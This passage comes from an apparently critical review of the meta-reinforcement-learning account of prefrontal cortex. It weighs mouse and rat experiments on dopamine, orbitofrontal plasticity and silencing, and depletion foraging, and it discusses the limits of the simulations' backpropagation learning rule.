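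A 2024 result from Marta Blanco-Pozo, Thomas Akam and Mark Walton is harder to reconcile with this dual role. They recorded and manipulated dopamine in mice doing a two-step task. The dopamine signals reflected values inferred from the task's structure, much as in the simulation of Bromberg-Martin's experiment. Rewards strongly affected the mice's later choices, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome did not.

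If dopamine were the main carrier of reward information to the fast learner, these manipulations should have changed the mice's next choices, but they did not. The theory can accommodate this result because other signals, such as taste, could carry that information. The standard account has more difficulty because it needs the dopamine signal to change the value of the choice. But the mice's choices also fit the hidden-condition account, in which a reward matters because it indicates which condition the task is in. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their findings with a model of that kind, in which a cortical network learned by predicting its next observations and the basal ganglia learned values and actions from dopamine prediction errors.

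### Damage to the frontal cortex and the learning set

In Harlow's task, the theory places the fast learner in the prefrontal cortex, so damage there should impair one-trial learning. Philip Browning, Alexander Easton and David Gaffan reported in 2007 that learning sets disappeared in macaques after surgery disconnected the frontal cortex from the inferior temporal cortex, which processes how objects look. This confirms that learning sets depend on the two areas working together. The same result would be expected if the frontal cortex held an abstract rule of the kind Restle proposed, regardless of how the monkey had learned it.

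The theory attributes slow learning to a region's synapses and fast learning to its activity. Lesions remove both at once, so they test the theory only crudely. A more precise test requires a way to interfere with one and leave the other working.

### Blocking synaptic change in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied meta-reinforcement learning in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice. Each mouse, with its head held still, licked a left or right spout for water. On each trial, the apparatus loaded one spout with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1, or used probabilities of 0.525 and 0.175. The probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Once loaded, a spout stayed loaded until the mouse collected the water.

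Over weeks of training, the mice learned to choose the side that had recently been rewarded more often. This amounts to learning how to learn, because the same method for finding the better side kept working as that side changed. Hattori and colleagues also trained five recurrent networks on the task, updating each network's weights only at the end of each 500-trial session.

To block synaptic change, researchers made neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex produce a protein that, under blue light, inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme synapses need to strengthen. In brain slices, the light blocked the normal growth of dendritic spines, the small structures that receive most excitatory connections. According to earlier work, the inhibitor leaves synapses that have already strengthened intact. The researchers switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive sessions. Five mice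 had the inhibitor, and five littermates had a harmless fluorescent protein.

The two groups performed alike during the first five days. After that, the mice with the inhibitor chose the better side less often and took longer to develop a stable way of using past rewards. The difference persisted to the end of training. Blocking CaMKII therefore slowed learning but didn't prevent it, perhaps because the block was incomplete or because other regions contributed.

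A second group of five mice trained without the light until they were experts, and the researchers then applied it in every other session. The light had no detectable effect on performance or on how the mice used past rewards. The earlier delay makes it unlikely that the light failed to work. With only five mice, however, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Hattori and colleagues' result matches the first prediction better than any other in the literature on the two tasks, because the same intervention impaired slow learning and spared fast learning. It rules out a version of the standard account in which each reward produces learning by changing CaMKII-dependent synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex. But the standard account usually places those changes in the striatum, where Hattori and colleagues did not block them. They also note that their inhibitor leaves other forms of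 plasticity working, such as short-lived changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. Fast learning in the experts could therefore still have depended on synaptic changes.

### Silencing the same cortex

Hattori and colleagues then tested whether expert mice needed orbitofrontal activity. They used red light to activate inhibitory neurons there, which silenced the region on both sides of the brain. They silenced it on about 13% of trials, chosen at random, from shortly after one outcome until the next choice. On those trials the mice largely stopped using past rewards. Mice that received the light but lacked the light-sensitive channel showed no such change.

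During silencing, the mice fell back on a preference for one side instead of choosing at random. This preference drifted slowly from day to day and did not depend on which half of the brain the researchers had silenced. Silencing 30% of a trained network's units just before a choice had similar effects, reducing the influence of past outcomes and increasing a fixed bias.

Jensen counts the study as further evidence for the theory and describes learning within a session as relying on recurrent dynamics in the orbitofrontal cortex. The experiments show that the mice needed activity there, but not that this activity stored what they had learned from recent trials, and one finding suggests that it did not do so alone. Silencing affected only the next choice, and on the trials that followed the mice largely recovered their use of past rewards. In a network whose only record of recent outcomes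 is its own activity, wiping out that activity should also erase the record. The mice's record must have survived either in activity that the light didn't suppress or somewhere else, such as another region or the synapses. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other regions help to maintain values.

The researchers also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of seven mice during training, using a microscope that detects calcium, which rises in a neuron when it fires. They could use the activity of groups of 55 neurons to estimate the value of the last choice, the total value of both sides and the difference in value between them. Slow drift in both neural activity and value can make the two appear related when they aren't, so the researchers used the change in activity from one trial to the next to estimate the change in value.

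All three signals grew stronger with training in the networks. In the mice, the first two did, but the signal for the difference between the sides did not (p = 0.22), although that difference should drive the choice. In both mice and networks, the pattern of activity that represented value shifted a great deal between early sessions and then settled. It was most stable between sessions in which the animal or network also used past rewards in a similar way.

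If slow synaptic learning shapes these patterns, blocking it should change them. Hattori and colleagues found no change in how the population encoded value after 30 sessions with the inhibitor. They made this comparison to check that the treatment had not damaged the neurons, and the treated mice had learned part of the task by then, so the result is not strong evidence against the theory. Still, it leaves unclear whether the recorded patterns show what plasticity did, even though the inhibitor experiment shows that plasticity mattered.

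### A rule about depletion in rats

In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a new rule. Their maze had three patches with two reward ports each, and each port had a basic chance of reward of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The rats first spent one to two weeks on a version in which these chances stayed fixed for 60 trials at a time.

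Then the researchers introduced depletion. Going back and forth between the two ports of a patch lowered their chances of reward, which recovered only when the rat moved to another patch. If each return multiplies the chance by 0.8, for example, a chance of 0.8 falls to 0.64, then 0.51, then 0.41. The starting chances stayed the same within a session but moved to different ports between sessions. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials.

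At first the rats stayed at a patch until its rewards ran out, as they would if they valued each patch by its recent rewards. Within a week, they often left a patch immediately after a reward, visited a poorer patch briefly and returned to the best one, even if the brief visit had been rewarded. Sun and colleagues fitted a model of choice with a factor for how much depletion the rat expected. The factor started close to 1, which means no expected depletion, and fell towards the true value of 0.8.

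Electrodes recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate from this activity the *switch value*, which measures how attractive it is to leave the current patch for the best alternative. The results differed between the first day with the new rule and days five to seven.

When a rat re-entered a patch it had previously depleted, the decoded switch value dropped much further than it had early in training, before the rat knew the outcome of its visit, as if it expected the patch to have recovered. Three of the four rats showed this. The response to outcomes also changed. On the first day, a reward lowered the switch value compared with an omission, as simple reward learning predicts. Later, the switch value rose after either outcome, because each visit also brought the patch closer to depletion.

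The average strength with which single neurons encoded value did not change, but the way the population's activity moved from one state to the next did. According to the theory, this is where a new learning procedure should appear. The network updated value from outcomes in the early sessions, and in the late sessions it also applied the rule.

These recordings favour accounts in which the cortex has knowledge of the task over those in which it has only stored values. They are less useful for distinguishing meta-RL from its other rival. Sun and colleagues did not measure or block synaptic change or manipulate dopamine, so the new dynamics might have come from learning that did not depend on reward. They also did not silence the medial prefrontal cortex, so its activity may have reflected a calculation that another region carried out.

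The rats' change of strategy looks goal-directed because they left a patch that had just rewarded them, but after a week they could also have formed a habit of leaving after a certain number of visits. Sun and colleagues kept the depletion rule throughout, so nobody knows how quickly the rats would have changed their behavior if a patch had stopped depleting.

### The learning rule

The simulations use a prediction error that resembles a dopamine signal, but turn it into weight changes through backpropagation through time, a method that brains almost certainly do not use. The program stores the network's activity for up to 100 to 300 steps, depending on the task. It then works backwards through the record, calculating how a small change in each weight would have affected every later output. Finally, it uses the prediction error to decide how much to change each weight.

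A synapse has no such record, and it has no access to the strengths of the other synapses through which its effects pass. Dopamine delivers much the same signal to many synapses at once, which provides far less information than the individual correction that backpropagation calculates for each weight. The simulations therefore show what a recurrent network can learn from reward when every weight gets a precise correction, but not whether it could learn the same thing from a broadcast signal.

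Hattori and colleagues accept that the learning rule in the mouse cortex probably differs from the one in their networks, but argue that both the cortex and the networks use a single network for slow learning through changes in connections and fast learning through changes in activity. This is a good defence of the two loops, but it gives less support to the claim that dopamine drives the outer one, because the orbitofrontal experiment blocked synaptic change and did not manipulate dopamine. Jensen points out that learning from occasional rewards tends to be noisy and unstable and may settle on poor solutions, even with backpropagation. Most of Wang and colleagues' Harlow networks fell short of maximal performance with backpropagation. A cruder rule might do worse, and a simulation with a biologically plausible rule would be a fairer test of whether Wang and colleagues' three premises are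 sufficient.

### One network for the whole prefrontal cortex

Wang and colleagues' single network leaves out the differences in cells and connections between prefrontal regions, yet their theory explains findings from several regions. Tsutsui and colleagues found choice and reward signals in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, while in a second experiment, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex tracked how quickly the odds were changing. In the simulation of the second experiment, about 37% of the units tracked this rate. Because the model has no separate regions, it can't explain why one region would track the rate and another would not.

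Wang and colleagues agree that this is a limitation and call for models with separate regions. They also consider why meta-RL should arise in the prefrontal cortex when other parts of the cortex also form loops with the basal ganglia. They tentatively suggest that a loop needs information about recent actions and rewards, and activity that lasts long enough to connect them. Loops for movement and sensation may lack one or the other. This explanation can be tested.

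From experiments in rodents, Hattori and colleagues propose that the orbitofrontal cortex serves as at least the actor, with the critic perhaps in other prefrontal areas, the striatum or the midbrain. That would be closer to the two-part network in the dopamine simulation than to the single network in the other simulations. Hattori and colleagues' networks used ordinary recurrent units instead of LSTMs, which fits Wang and colleagues' statement that the effect relies only on recurrence.

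### Learning without reward

Animals also learn about their surroundings without reward. A rat that has explored a maze without food can find its way quickly once food appears, and Daw and colleagues' participants learned the structure of the two-step task partly from instructions. If the prefrontal cortex can acquire a model of a task in these ways, its knowledge of the task doesn't have to come from dopamine-driven learning.

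Wang and colleagues' claim allows for this, since they write that the role of the prefrontal cortex in model-based control could arise "at least in part" from dopamine-driven learning. But this weaker claim is also harder to test, because it would be true of a brain that learned most of a task's structure by prediction and a little by reward.

Language models show how learning from prediction and learning from reward could combine. Jensen notes that training a language model to converse with people by reward alone would be nearly impossible. Developers first train it to predict text, which gives it useful representations and makes reward training much easier. Similarly, in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, the cortex learns by prediction and the basal ganglia learn from reward.

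The obvious way to test this is to disturb dopamine during early training, as in the second prediction. None of the experiments described here did so, and choices alone might not give a clear answer. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, too, an animal needs dopamine to learn which action is rewarded in each hidden condition, so without it the animal would probably fail to develop the model-based signature on either account. Prefrontal activity in these animals should fail to distinguish the hidden conditions if reward training builds the representation of them, but should distinguish them if prediction builds it, even though the animals' choices show no sign of it.

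Such an experiment would also have to separate dopamine's effect on learning from its effects on motivation and movement. Researchers could disturb the signal only briefly, at the time of each outcome, and test the animals after the disturbance has stopped. They could also give a second group the same treatment after it has learned the task.

The third prediction is no better at distinguishing between the two accounts. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Takahashi and colleagues, which found that expectation-related changes in dopamine neuron firing depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. Both accounts predict this if the orbitofrontal cortex represents the hidden condition, regardless of how it learned to do so.

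### Whether the animals paid for information

None of these studies measured whether subjects would give up reward to gain information, and some of the tasks could not have shown it. In Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' task, monkeys saw one target at a time, so they could not choose what to find out.

Hattori and colleagues' mice did have a choice, but the way the spouts kept their water makes it hard to interpret. If a spout's chance of being loaded on each trial is A, and the mouse has ignored it for the last n trials, the chance that water is waiting is

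1 − (1 − A)ⁿ⁺¹.

With A = 0.1 and n = 8, the probability of reward at the poorer spout is 0.61, slightly more than the 0.6 at the other spout. Visiting the poorer side can therefore be the better choice for immediate reward, even if it provides no useful information. The trained networks learned to exploit this by alternating between sides, though the mice apparently did not. A mouse that switched sides might also have been checking whether the odds had changed, but the switch alone is not enough to tell.

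Sun and colleagues' rats gave up immediate reward when they made detours. If the next two visits to the current patch would be rewarded with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, for example, staying brings 0.7 rewards on average. If a poorer patch offers 0.2 and the current patch would recover to 0.8 during the detour, leaving and returning brings 1.0. The rat gains because the patch recovers, and would gain just as much if the detour taught it nothing. Its first visits in each session more likely had informational value, because it did not yet know which patch was best, but Sun and colleagues did not separate that value from the rewards the rat expected along the way.

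The simulation of Stopper and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether the network uses the value of information. Suppose the risky option gives a reward once in the five forced choices. If its good and bad versions were equally likely at the start, the probability that it is the good one is now about 0.30. Its expected reward is then 0.95, against 1 for the safe option, so trying it gives up 0.05 in expected reward on that choice. But a win would raise the probability to 0.63 and the expected reward to about 1.45. Because 19 choices would remain, one more try would be worth about 2 in extra reward, ignoring discounting, even if the agent always chose the safe option after a loss. A network that used the value of information should take the risky option here. Wang and colleagues report only how often the network did so in each condition overall, which mixes these cases with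 those where the risky option already looked better.
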